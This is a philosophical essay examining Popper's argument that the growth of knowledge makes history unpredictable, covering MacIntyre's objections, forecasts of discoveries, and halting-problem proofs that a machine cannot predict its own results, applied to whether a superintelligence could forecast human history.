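# Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted, and whether it limits a superintelligent forecaster

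## Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific methods. He reasoned that history depends heavily on what people discover, and that people cannot know now what they will discover only later.

Popper was writing against political thinkers, above all Marx, who believed they had found the laws of history. His argument also bears on the abilities of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task, including forecasting. Such a system might try to steer a society, so it matters whether Popper's argument rules out its predicting where that society was heading. The answer depends more on his reasons than on his conclusion.

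### What Popper meant by historicism

Popper uses "historicism" for the view that social science should above all predict the course of history, and that it can do so by finding the laws, rhythms or trends that underlie it. Historians mostly use the word for a cautious, interpretive way of studying the past. In *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper explains that he chose the unfamiliar label to avoid quarrels over which doctrines "really" belonged to historicism. He also admits that he invented arguments for historicism that no historicist had put forward, so that he would have a position worth attacking.

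McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, names Plato, Vico, Comte, Hegel, Marx, Mill, Spengler and Toynbee as the chief thinkers Popper had in mind. The most important was Marx, whose theory holds that class struggle drives societies from feudalism to capitalism, then to socialism and finally to communism, and that no society can skip a stage. Some of Marx's followers openly claimed to be able to predict history. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who held that social science can predict just as natural science can, though only the direction of events and not their dates.

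Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919. In a late interview, partly reproduced in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he described the doctrine as a trap. By its reasoning, if communism is bound to come, anyone who resists it shares the blame for the deaths the resistance causes, and a young man who hates violence has a duty to help it along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he later watched Austria's Marxists treat fascism as a necessary step towards the fall of capitalism. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Popper, by then in New Zealand, turned to political philosophy. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

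Scholars disagree about whether Marx was a historicist. Hudelson argued in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Marx did not hold many of the tenets Popper attributed to him. Others have read Marx as describing tendencies that might not prevail. But Novack, a Marxist arguing against Popper in *Understanding History*, insisted that history has regularities people can know scientifically and use to foresee the future. An article in Mises Wire sensibly leaves Marx aside, since Popper claimed to refute anyone who professes to predict the course of history, and readers can judge that claim without settling what Marx thought.

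### The five statements

Popper had the main idea by the winter of 1919–20, by his own account, and read a first version of the book to friends in Brussels early in 1936. A philosophical journal rejected it, and the economics journal *Economica* printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. In all this he was arguing that historicism is a poor method, one that yields no results. He did not think he had refuted it. In the 1957 preface he made the stronger claim that predicting the course of history is impossible "for strictly logical reasons", and he set out the argument in five statements. In paraphrase:

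1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method lets us predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict how human history will go.
4. There can therefore be no "theoretical history", a science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for the physical world and would support predictions in the same way.
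5. The basic aim of historicism is a mistake, and historicism collapses.

Only statements 1 and 2 are premises. The other three follow in a row, each from the one before.

The claim that knowledge influences history needs little defence. McDonough's example is the discovery of antibiotics, which had a massive influence that nobody could have foreseen. Popper thought that even a strict materialist had to agree, since someone who believes that ideas are by-products of economic conditions can still accept that those ideas go on to influence history.

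McDonough uses the English economist Thomas Malthus to show how the first two statements lead to the third. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day that mass starvation would soon become inevitable, because resources were finite and population was growing. The starvation did not come, because people learned to produce more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus could not have included those discoveries in his forecast. The case illustrates the argument but does not prove it, since a forecast can also fail because the forecaster was careless, and a more able forecaster might have foreseen some of those improvements.

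Statement 3 is too strong as it stands. Knowledge may influence history, but some events will turn out much the same whatever anyone discovers. New inventions are unlikely to upset a forecast of how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in five years, but they could easily upset a forecast of what those people's grandchildren will die of. Popper immediately added that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, so the limit on prediction is a matter of degree.

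The words "rational or scientific" restrict the argument further. A guess may come true, but Popper denied that any method exists that would justify the prediction. McDonough therefore thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science, but not Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who claimed an intuitive feeling for the destiny of civilisations. McDonough also notes that Popper wrote "human knowledge" in statement 1 and "scientific knowledge" in statement 2, so the two premises do not quite connect. The gap is small, because Popper needs only the premise that scientific knowledge strongly influences history, which the example of antibiotics is enough to show.

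### Conditional predictions, prophecies and trends

Popper thought his argument still allowed conditional predictions about society, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Economists could therefore go on testing their theories by predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". A physicist can tell you under what conditions a boiler will explode. Similarly, Popper wrote, an economist can tell you that a black market will grow up where goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. He used the word "prophecy" for an unconditional prediction that Y will happen.

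Popper explained that scientists make unconditional forecasts by combining a conditional prediction with the fact that its condition holds. A doctor who knows that scarlet fever causes a rash can predict that a patient diagnosed with it will have one. Astronomers predict eclipses the same way, and can do so far ahead because empty space shields the solar system from interference and its motions repeat. Popper held that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and modern society is not such a system. This is in large part because new discoveries can remove conditions that a forecaster took for granted, as better farming did with Malthus's forecast. A social scientist could therefore know many true if-then statements about societies and still be unable to say what will happen in fifty years, because they wouldn't know which conditions will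 hold then.

Some current work on history is of a kind that Popper allowed. In Peter Turchin's cliodynamics, the quantitative study of how societies change, researchers build mathematical models and test their predictions on historical data. Turchin distinguishes this from prophecy. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* fairly concludes that Popper's argument need not rule out such work.

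Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend occurs in a particular place for a limited time and can stop when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravitation will still hold. But if a child measures one foot at age one and two feet at age two, we can't infer that the child will measure fifty feet at fifty. Popper thought historicists had mistaken long trends, especially technical progress, for laws.

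It is less clear than it looks how much this rules out, as an exchange about AI forecasts shows. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* is a polemic against longtermism, the view that gives great moral weight to the far future. It uses Popper's distinction to criticize people who forecast the arrival of superintelligence. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that forecasting AI differs only in degree from forecasting the climate. He pointed out that climate forecasters also extrapolate social trends, and that AI forecasters can put their claims in the form "if computing power keeps getting cheaper at this rate, a machine to match the brain will cost so much by such a year". The polemic replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends alone.

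A climate forecast relies heavily on physical laws, but it also includes an assumption about how much fuel people will burn, and that amount depends partly on what they invent. Popper permitted conditional predictions, such as those that begin "if the trend continues", but he would not permit a forecaster to drop the condition later, once the forecast has become familiar.

The distinction between laws and trends is not enough to refute historicism, however. Hudelson objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and he was right that this distinction does not show it, since laws could exist even though trends are not laws. Popper therefore also needs statement 2, the claim about knowledge, because a law that fixed the course of history would have to hold whatever people went on to discover. His political conclusion, which favours small reforms that people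 can check and correct, also relies on the claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted.

### Why future knowledge should be unpredictable

Popper called statement 2 the decisive step and gave it two supports of very different kinds.

One of Popper's arguments is that if human knowledge really grows, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of somebody in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. That idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not of the future. Anyone who predicts a discovery in full has therefore already made it. Popper found this argument convincing and its reasoning sound, but said it was not a logical proof.

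Popper's claim that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow is nearly true by definition, because anything we already know today is not something we shall know only tomorrow. But "we" refers to the same people on both days. A mathematics teacher knows in September much of what the class will know only in June, which is consistent with Popper's claim because the teacher and the class are not the same "we". So the claim shows that a group cannot know now what it will learn only later, but it does not obviously show that nobody outside the group can know it.

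The other support is a formal claim, for which Popper had published a proof in 1950 and later a version he considered better. No scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict by scientific methods "its own future results". A predictor that tries will get its answer only after the event, so the answer is a retrodiction, a statement about the past. Popper added that the argument, being purely logical, applies to predictors of any complexity, including interacting "societies" of predictors, and he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He conceded that readers might accept the logic and still suspect that so formal an argument had no real importance.

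The two supports are independent, so someone might accept the single sentence as obvious and still find a flaw in the proof of the formal claim, or the reverse. The sentence depends on what it means to discover something, and the formal claim depends on what a predictor can work out about itself before the event.

Popper's formal claim covers machines as well as human planners. He named calculating machines and made no exception for complexity, so the claim also applies to a superintelligence. But he claimed only that a predictor cannot predict its own results. The claim does not address a machine that predicts what somebody else will discover.

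### Two readings

That leaves two ways to take the argument, and they give opposite answers about a superintelligence that forecasts human history.

On the broad reading of Popper's argument, no forecaster, however able, can predict how knowledge will grow, and so none can predict history where knowledge affects it. The five statements suggest this reading, and what Popper wrote about societies gives it some support. A forecaster inside a society is part of it, so the forecaster's discoveries become part of the society's knowledge. If it could predict everything its society will come to know, it would also have predicted its own discoveries, which the formal claim rules out.

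On the narrow reading, the argument limits only a forecaster that is predicting itself or something as capable as itself. It applies to human planners because they would need to foresee discoveries made by people like themselves. An equal can reach a result as soon as the forecaster can, so the forecaster has no head start. A superintelligence might have a head start over human scientists, and Popper's proof does not rule out its foreseeing much of what they will discover. It would lose that advantage as its own inventions began to change the society, because it would then have to forecast itself as well.

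## Conceptual analysis: what about future knowledge cannot be known in advance

Popper's informal reason for statement 2 is that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. The broad reading of his argument requires this claim to be true for every forecaster and for everything that matters about a future discovery. The example philosophers usually give for the claim shows that it holds for much less than that.

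### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses an example he credits to Popper in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), where he attacks managers and civil servants who claim to have a science of society. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first finds words, with difficulty, for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

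MacIntyre generalises from this to every invention that consists of a radically new concept, since saying what the concept is amounts to inventing it. He therefore thinks the idea of predicting a radical conceptual innovation is incoherent. He extends the point from physics to the invention of tragedy in Athens and Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone. He adds that we can't predict our own future without predicting the future of physics, because our society is built on physics.

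MacIntyre uses the word "radically" to account for Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before anyone had built a useful one. He argues that anybody who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine was a new idea but not a radically new one. He also excludes lucky prophecy, such as that of Mother Shipton, a legendary sixteenth-century English seer who supposedly foretold aeroplanes but had no rational grounds for doing so.

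The wheel example favours Popper, though, because once you can describe a wheel you can more or less make one. Describing an aeroplane as a machine that flies like a bird leaves nearly all the work to do. Similarly, *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) gives the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without any idea how to build a set. MacIntyre attributes the difference to how new the concept is, but it seems to depend at least as much on how much the description tells you about making the thing. For most inventions, a forecaster can give some rough description without having made the invention, and a forecast in those terms can still be useful.

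### Four forecasts about one discovery

A doctor in 1920 could try to forecast the content of a future cure for bacterial infections, meaning which substance will work and how. She could also try to forecast its occurrence (that somebody will find such a substance at all), its timing (say, within twenty-five years), or its effects (for instance, that far fewer women will die after giving birth).

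Of the four forecasts, Popper's argument rules out only the one about content. If the doctor could say in 1920 that a certain mould secretes a substance that kills bacteria and leaves the patient unharmed, and say how to purify it, she would have discovered penicillin. The other three forecasts require only the idea of a drug that kills the germ and spares the patient, an idea the German scientist Paul Ehrlich had worked with before the First World War. So McDonough's remark that nobody could have foreseen the influence of antibiotics is only partly right. The doctor would hardly have guessed that farmers would feed the drugs to healthy chickens to fatten them, but anyone would have expected such a drug to reduce deaths.

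She may still have lacked good grounds for predicting that the drug would come. For all she knew, no such substance existed. She would have been relying on a run of recent successes in medicine, and Popper would have told her that such a trend can stop. That is a fair objection to her evidence, but it is not the "strictly logical" objection he thought he had.

The effects of a discovery do sometimes depend on its content. MacIntyre argues that before Alan Turing proved the theorem behind much of modern computing, in the 1930s, nobody could rationally have predicted the proof or, therefore, the later work on computing machines that relied on it. He allows that Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers a century earlier, may count as a precursor, but says this would not affect the conceptual point. It does affect how much follows from that point, because Babbage's designs show that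 someone without Turing's theorem could expect machines that carry out any calculation, and expect them to be useful. Only the part of the later work that needed the theorem itself was unforeseeable.

Predicting that a discovery will occur is also different from predicting when. A forecaster of discoveries may well be like Bukharin, who in Jordan's account gave directions but no dates. MacIntyre grants that researchers since Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, have developed well-established explanations of how often some types of discovery occur in particular periods. This concession helps the forecaster more than MacIntyre seems to notice. Explaining past rates is not the same as forecasting future ones, but a forecaster who knows why discoveries were frequent in one period and not in another has a starting point.

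A forecast that a discovery will occur can include the discovery's content if the forecaster words it carelessly. If she knows that mathematicians will come to know that a certain conjecture is true, she already knows that it is true, because people can only know what is true. She can avoid this by naming only the question the discovery will answer, and forecasting that mathematicians will settle whether the conjecture is true.

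MacIntyre gives an example of the same distinction, though he applies it to decisions. A chess player and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. While the player is hesitating between moving his knight and his bishop, someone tells him that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the move his brother made, but not yet which piece he will move. Similarly, a physicist can have good reasons to predict that her colleagues will find out what dark matter consists of, without knowing what it consists of.

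A forecaster can sometimes assign probabilities even to the content of future knowledge. Suppose a large trial of a heart drug will report in two years. Its result is clearly future knowledge, since nobody has it today and doctors will act on it when it comes. Yet anyone can write down the possible results now, and someone who has studied similar drugs can sensibly say that this one has a 40 per cent chance of working. Popper is right that nobody can know the result in advance, but that doesn't prevent anyone from estimating its probability.

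A forecaster can give such odds only if she can list the possible discoveries. No one in the Old Stone Age could have put a 10 per cent chance on the wheel, because no one had thought of it. At most they could have put some chance on "a better way of moving heavy stones", which is again a forecast of occurrence. MacIntyre's radically new concepts therefore do limit prediction. When a discovery depends on such a concept, a forecaster can only give odds that something she hasn't thought of will turn up.

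### How much comes from the definition

The Mises Wire essay objects that Popper's sentence is too close to being true by definition to support his conclusion. The essayist compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the answers to some of the exam questions, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question whose answer you don't know. That is indeed impossible, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, since a student might know all the answers. Similarly, Popper's sentence doesn't show that people in future will know things that nobody knows now, let alone many such things.

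Some of Popper's admirers openly draw too broad a conclusion from the definition of future knowledge. Routledge, the publisher of *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", because the future depends on knowledge that by definition we lack. But the definition doesn't rule out all futurology, because it leaves open how much knowledge is missing and how much of the future depends on it.

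The essayist expects people to keep learning things that no one anticipated, because they learned an enormous amount that way in the past. But he objects that this expectation rests on past experience, whereas Popper claimed to have a logical argument. The objection seems right, and Popper partly admits it by beginning his sentence with "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge."

To conclude anything about the next century, Popper has to drop the "if" and say that knowledge will in fact keep growing and changing history. Eerik Lagerspetz, who reconstructs the argument in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004) and defends it against some of its critics, also holds that it rests on a weak form of historicism. This seems plausible, because the claim that discoveries will always upset historical forecasts is itself a general prediction about all future history. Popper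 could accept making such a prediction, since it is modest and doesn't involve historical stages or destinies. But he couldn't then object to forecasts of occurrence as such, because his argument needs one.

Doubts of this general kind are decades old. Peter Urbach published a paper titled *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* in 1978 and another, on the good and bad arguments against historicism, in 1985.

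A less obvious difficulty is that "knowledge" changes meaning between the two premises. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees with the positivists that an addition to scientific knowledge has to withstand tests of its predictive success. By that standard, stating a theory is not enough to have the knowledge. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described an element that no one had seen, including its approximate atomic weight and density, and in 1875 a French chemist found it and named it gallium. By Rosenberg's standard, chemists gained the knowledge in 1875, although Mendeleev had written down much of its content four years earlier.

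A follower of Popper will answer that Mendeleev's conjecture was already part of the knowledge of 1871. This fits Popper's view that all scientific knowledge is conjecture. But if knowledge grows when somebody first has an idea, statement 1 becomes less plausible, because ideas in one person's notebook rarely change history. Penicillin changed history once doctors accepted the drug and factories could make it. Statement 1 is most plausible when "knowledge" means what people accept and use, which is roughly how the Mises Wire essayist understands Popper's use of the word, but the one-line reason works best when it means anything that anybody has thought of. The argument therefore does not rule out a forecaster who has thought of something that the world has yet to accept.

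McDonough instead traces statement 2 to Popper's indeterminism, his belief that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud, never quite orderly, so that nobody can see far ahead in social life. Popper did believe this, but the sentence about today and tomorrow doesn't depend on it. MacIntyre argues, convincingly, that the kinds of unpredictability he describes could exist in a fully deterministic world. Engineers might be able to explain every electrical impulse in a computer, and the computer would still be unable to predict the outcome of decisions it had not yet made. Indeterminism also wouldn't give Popper the strict impossibility he wanted, because forecasters can still assign probabilities to uncertain events, as they do with the weather.

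### From discoveries to history

Even if Popper is right that forecasters can't know the content of future discoveries, statement 3 still requires those discoveries to change the particular thing being predicted.

The Mises Wire essayist supposes that Popper is right and that the Marxists are also right that economic laws doom capitalism. He sees no contradiction, because we might be unable to know all the important developments to come and still know one of them. He mentions an "obvious Popperian rejoinder" but leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably it is that we can't be sure of any single development either, since capitalism might survive because of something no one has thought of yet.

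This rejoinder relies on the word "might", but a meteor might thwart any prediction too. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism (1995)* describes how the philosopher G. A. Cohen dealt with meteors in his reconstruction of Marx's theory of history. Cohen's Marx says that societies tend to develop their productive forces in normal conditions, so a meteor that wiped out human society would not count against the theory. A historicist can hardly treat awkward discoveries the same way, because discoveries are a normal part of modern history, and a theory on which productive forces keep developing depends on people learning new things. But Popper can't win merely by saying that a discovery might come along, because his argument depends on how likely one is to come along and matter.

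How likely a discovery is to upset a forecast depends on the kind of discovery as well as on the outcome being forecast. Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger took this sensible approach in 1975, defending prediction in the social sciences by looking at the type of future knowledge involved. New crops and fertilisers could upset a forecast of a country's food imports, but advances in the study of Etruscan are unlikely to.

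McDonough takes this further on Spengler's behalf. If scientific knowledge changes only the surface of history and cannot alter the destiny that Spengler claimed to feel, then statements 1 and 2 could be true and that destiny still predictable. McDonough's example is Mary, who wrecks every relationship just as it becomes serious. A psychiatrist helps her see that she fears intimacy. With this knowledge, she gets engaged again, but a few days before the wedding she boards a bus and disappears for a week.

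Spengler will not persuade anyone who doubts that cultures have fates, and McDonough claims only that Popper has given no argument against this sort of wisdom. But the point of Mary's story doesn't depend on fate. New knowledge often fails to change the outcome, because people don't act on it or because other causes are stronger. This helps the forecaster, who can sometimes predict that a discovery will make little difference.

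Some simple arithmetic shows how far ignorance of content spoils a forecast. Take an outcome, say that a country will import more than half its food in twenty years' time. The forecaster lists every relevant discovery she can think of, gives each a chance, and works out the chance of the outcome across all of them. Call the result *p*. Then let *q* be the chance that some discovery that is not on her list arrives in time to matter. She has no idea which way such a discovery would push, so she has to allow that it might make the outcome certain or impossible. The true chance of the outcome then lies somewhere between

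(1 − *q*) × *p*  and  (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q*.

The gap between the two bounds is exactly *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.05, the chance lies between about 0.86 and 0.91, and the forecast is almost as informative as it would be if *q* were zero. If *q* is 0.5, the chance lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and a government planning its farms would learn very little from the forecast. Popper's argument is consistent with both cases, because it shows that *q* is rarely zero where knowledge matters but cannot show how large *q* is.

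MacIntyre would probably say that nobody can estimate *q*. He thinks that a situation as complex as a war has no definite list of factors at the start, so a forecaster who imagines one is relying on hindsight. He describes a board game of the battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although General Lee, surely the better commander, lost. The player knows which units will turn up, where the fighting will stop and how long the early stages will last, while Lee did not even know that he was about to fight that battle.

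MacIntyre's other case is a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War by Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell. The Tet offensive proved its predictions wrong, and Milstein and Mitchell proposed including the causes of Tet in future studies. MacIntyre thinks this misses the point, because something else will upset the predictions next time. Tet was an enemy's decision rather than a discovery, but it poses much the same difficulty for a forecaster.

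He is right that the list is never complete, which is why the arithmetic includes *q*. The forecaster can estimate *q* without knowing what is missing from her list, by counting how often things missing from such lists have upset forecasts of the same sort. MacIntyre mentions that Machiavelli, who thought fortune would always have a share in human affairs, also believed we might be able to measure that share. In *The Prince* Machiavelli put it at about half. He was estimating the right quantity, though a modern forecaster would want a better method.

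Counting past upsets assumes that surprises will keep coming at roughly the old rate, and Popper would point out that this is another trend. A forecaster can state the assumption as a condition of the forecast, which Popper allows. The condition may fail. For example, if machines begin to make discoveries much faster than people do, *q* would be larger than the record suggests.

### Whose knowledge

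So far, the forecaster has mostly been someone who knows no more than her contemporaries. Popper's "we" refers to the same people on both days, so it leaves out cases like the mathematics teacher who is months ahead of her class. To make the difference exact, let K_F(t) be what the forecaster F knows at time t, and let K_S(t) be what the society S knows at that time. Let u be some later time.

Popper's sentence is true of both F and S. Anything F learns between t and u is in K_F(u) but not in K_F(t), so F doesn't know it at t, and the same is true of S. This doesn't determine whether something missing from K_S(t) is also missing from K_F(t). If it is in K_F(t), F already has the content of a discovery that S has yet to make.

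Suppose that on Monday the teacher asks a class of fourteen-year-olds to draw a semicircle, pick any point on the curve, join it to both ends of the diameter, and measure the angle at that point. She predicts that by Friday they will have found, and proved, that it is always a right angle. This result, Thales's theorem, is in K_F(Monday) but not in K_S(Monday).

She also predicts how they will prove it. Somebody will draw a line from the point to the centre of the circle, cutting the triangle in two. In each smaller triangle, two sides are radii, so two angles are equal. If the equal angles are *a* in one triangle and *b* in the other, the angles of the original triangle are *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. These add up to 180 degrees, so *a* + *b* is 90.

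On Friday the class has the theorem and this proof. The teacher has predicted the content of a discovery that was new to the whole class, without breaking any rule of logic. She could do this because she knew both the theorem and the class. A brilliant geometer with no experience of fourteen-year-olds would also have had the theorem in K_F(Monday), but might have been quite wrong about what the class would discover by Friday.

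Suppose that a girl at the back has a different proof. She rotates a copy of the triangle half a turn about the centre of the circle. The copy and the original together form a quadrilateral whose diagonals are equal and bisect each other, so it must be a rectangle. This proof is new to the teacher, so it is a later addition to K_F as well as to K_S. The teacher could not have predicted it on Monday, because then she would have had the proof on Monday. With twenty years' experience, though, she could have predicted that some pupil would surprise her before the summer.

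In the Stone Age conversation, the man who describes the wheel puts it into K_F, and because he describes it aloud, he also puts it into K_S, so nobody is left to invent it. Had he kept quiet, he could still have predicted that the people in the next valley, who already moved stones on rolling logs, would invent a wheel within ten years. His prediction would have been correct, because the wheel would have been new to them even though he already knew of it.

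The broad reading depends on counting the forecaster as a member of the society. K_F(t) can then contain nothing that K_S(t) lacks, so no society can foresee the content of its own discoveries. But this result depends on how we define the society. If we count a teacher as a member of her class, then "the class" knows Thales's theorem on Monday, but the pupils still learn it on Friday, as she predicted.

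The same way of counting would apply to a superintelligence. If we count it as part of human society, then society already knows whatever it knows, and so never makes a discovery that the machine foresaw. The principle is then true, but it doesn't rule out that the machine could have written down a scientist's next result last year.

MacIntyre extends his argument to machines. He imagines computers that move about, trade information, compete and make decisions, and he holds that they could not predict radical conceptual innovations for the same reasons that we cannot. The narrow reading supports this claim for a computer predicting its own innovations or those of its equals, but he gives no reason to think it holds for a computer predicting ours. He also admits that he has no proof that what is unpredictable today must remain unpredictable. He says only that he can't make sense of the suggestion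 that some future genius might make it predictable well enough to accept or reject it.

How much of people's future knowledge a superintelligence could foresee depends on how much of it the superintelligence already knows and how well it understands the people who will learn it. Analyzing the concept of knowledge shows that a forecaster can already know what others will learn, as a teacher does. The analysis can't show whether a machine would already know a few future theorems or most of the next fifty years of human science, or establish what any real forecaster can do.

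The forecaster's own discoveries reduce the overlap once they reach the society. If the teacher learns something on Wednesday and tells the class on Thursday, K_S(Friday) contains an item that was missing from K_F(Monday). MacIntyre makes a similar point about decisions. An observer may be able to predict things about me that I can't, but he can't predict his own undecided actions, so he can't predict me insofar as those actions will affect me. MacIntyre's "insofar" matters because a teacher who says little during the week is still in a strong position to forecast Friday.

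## Proofs that a machine cannot predict its own results

Popper's formal claim that no predictor can predict its own future results needs a proof, not just a definition of knowledge. He attempted one in a two-part 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, and again in *The Open Universe*, which he had mostly written by 1962 and published in 1982.

### Popper's attempts

In both works Popper attacked what he called scientific determinism, the view that a scientist with enough information could calculate any future event as precisely as she liked. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and so knew the future as well as the past. Popper thought that this intellect, which philosophers call Laplace's demon, should have no powers that a human scientist would lack in principle. So it cannot measure anything with infinite precision, and it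 has to predict the world from inside. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* quotes Popper's specification of a predictor that knows all the laws of physics, can do all the relevant mathematics and logic, is a physical thing, and belongs to the system it is predicting.

The 1950 paper contains three arguments against such a predictor. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) find fault with all three in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*.

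One argument is that a machine cannot finish describing its own present state, which it must do to predict itself. Writing the description changes the state, so the machine has to describe the writing as well. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble with his autobiography, which after a year's work has only reached his first day. A related argument is that a machine cannot store enough information about itself to make the prediction. If its memory holds a thousand digits, a complete copy of those digits fills the memory and leaves no room for the calculation.

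Rummens and Cuypers object that both of these arguments concern limited information, so neither shows whether a predictor with unlimited memory and perfect knowledge of the present would still fail. This objection is fair if the subject is determinism. But a superintelligence would have finite memory, so the limits would apply to it. They only stop it from having a complete description of itself, however, and useful forecasts rarely need one. An airline can forecast how many pilots it will need in five years without recording what every employee is thinking.

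The remaining argument relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine today whether it will be able to settle tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent. He argued that since the machine cannot decide the consistency question tomorrow, it cannot decide today's question either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not consider the question. An engineer could build one that prints an error message whenever somebody asks it about mathematics, and then anyone, including the machine, could predict today exactly what it will print when asked tomorrow.

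A machine that refused all mathematics would be a poor scientist, but this exception does show that Popper stated his conclusion too broadly. A program with the instruction "print 7 on Friday" can predict on Monday that it will print 7 on Friday. Popper's conclusion can only be that a predictor can't predict all of its own future results.

Rummens and Cuypers think Popper seems to admit that his 1950 arguments are not fully convincing. In *The Open Universe* he credited Alan Turing with the idea behind his proof. Sections 20 to 23 move from predicting history to predicting new theories, then argue that self-prediction is impossible and reject scientific determinism on that basis. The main difficulty in the book is time, since a machine that works out its own future by going through all its steps will get the answer too late.

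The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had already given up on Laplace's idea of a perfect predictor for a simpler reason: no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. Popper's reason is more interesting because it would apply even to a machine with plenty of memory.

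### A program that contradicts its own forecast

Turing's idea gives a much shorter proof than any of Popper's. Suppose a program, PREDICT, can forecast every program. Given a program's text and its input, PREDICT always returns one of three forecasts: the program will output "yes", it will output "no", or it will do neither. A program can take the text of a program as input, even its own, just as a spelling checker can check a file that contains its own code.

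Now write another program, CONTRARY, that includes a complete copy of PREDICT. It takes the text of any program *p* and follows two instructions:

1. Use PREDICT to forecast what *p* will output when its input is its own text.
2. If the forecast is "yes", output "no". If the forecast is anything else, output "yes".

When CONTRARY runs on its own text, instruction 1 produces a forecast of what that same run will output. If the forecast is "yes", CONTRARY outputs "no", and if the forecast is "no" or "neither", CONTRARY outputs "yes", so the forecast is always wrong. CONTRARY only runs PREDICT and reverses the result, so it could exist if PREDICT did, which means that PREDICT cannot exist.

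Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table of results with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as an input. CONTRARY differs from each program in the column for that program's own text, and these entries form the table's diagonal. If PREDICT existed, CONTRARY would be a program with its own row, so it would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. *Undecidability everywhere?* applies the argument to prediction in physics, and *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) treats the contrary program as an agent who responds to a prediction about herself by making it false.

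Turing's own theorem is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. The proof is the same except that the contrary program runs for ever if the forecast is that it will stop, and stops if the forecast is that it won't. PREDICT would solve the halting problem, because anyone can rewrite a program so that it outputs "yes" at the point where it would have stopped, so no program can do what PREDICT is supposed to do.

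The philosopher Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács summarises, thinks this is what makes deterministic systems unpredictable. He concludes that the result holds even if the forecaster keeps its forecast secret or is outside the universe, because CONTRARY calculates the forecast with its own copy of PREDICT. The argument requires only that something in the universe can run the forecaster's procedure. The case of someone who hears a forecast and defies it is different, because that person needs no copy of the forecaster.

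According to Takács, Rummens answered Gijsbers in 2024 that the halting problem is a formal, mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents. He has a point, because the proof makes strong assumptions. PREDICT has to be a program that returns a forecast for every program and is always right. If it may sometimes return "don't know", it can do so for CONTRARY and still be right whenever it makes a forecast. Lloyd (2013) states the result more carefully in *A Turing test for free will*, saying that a decision-maker asked about her own future decisions must sometimes answer wrongly or admit that she doesn't know.

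The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory. A real machine whose whole state consists of *n* binary digits has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same sequence of states forever. A larger machine could therefore find out whether it stops by counting its steps. The difficulty for real machines is getting the answer soon enough, since even 300 binary digits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

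### Getting the answer in time

Suppose that at noon a machine starts simulating itself step by step to calculate, by half past twelve, what it will be doing at one o'clock. Let *W* be the number of steps it takes between noon and half past twelve, and *V* the number it takes between half past twelve and one. The simulation has to reproduce all *W* + *V* steps, and reproducing a step takes at least one step, but the machine has only *W* steps available. So *W* would have to be at least *W* + *V*, which is impossible unless the machine does nothing after half past twelve.

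The calculation is part of what the machine has to calculate. A slower schedule doesn't help, because *W* appears on both sides for any choice of time. The machine can determine what it is doing at one o'clock no earlier than one o'clock, which is why Popper called such an answer a retrodiction.

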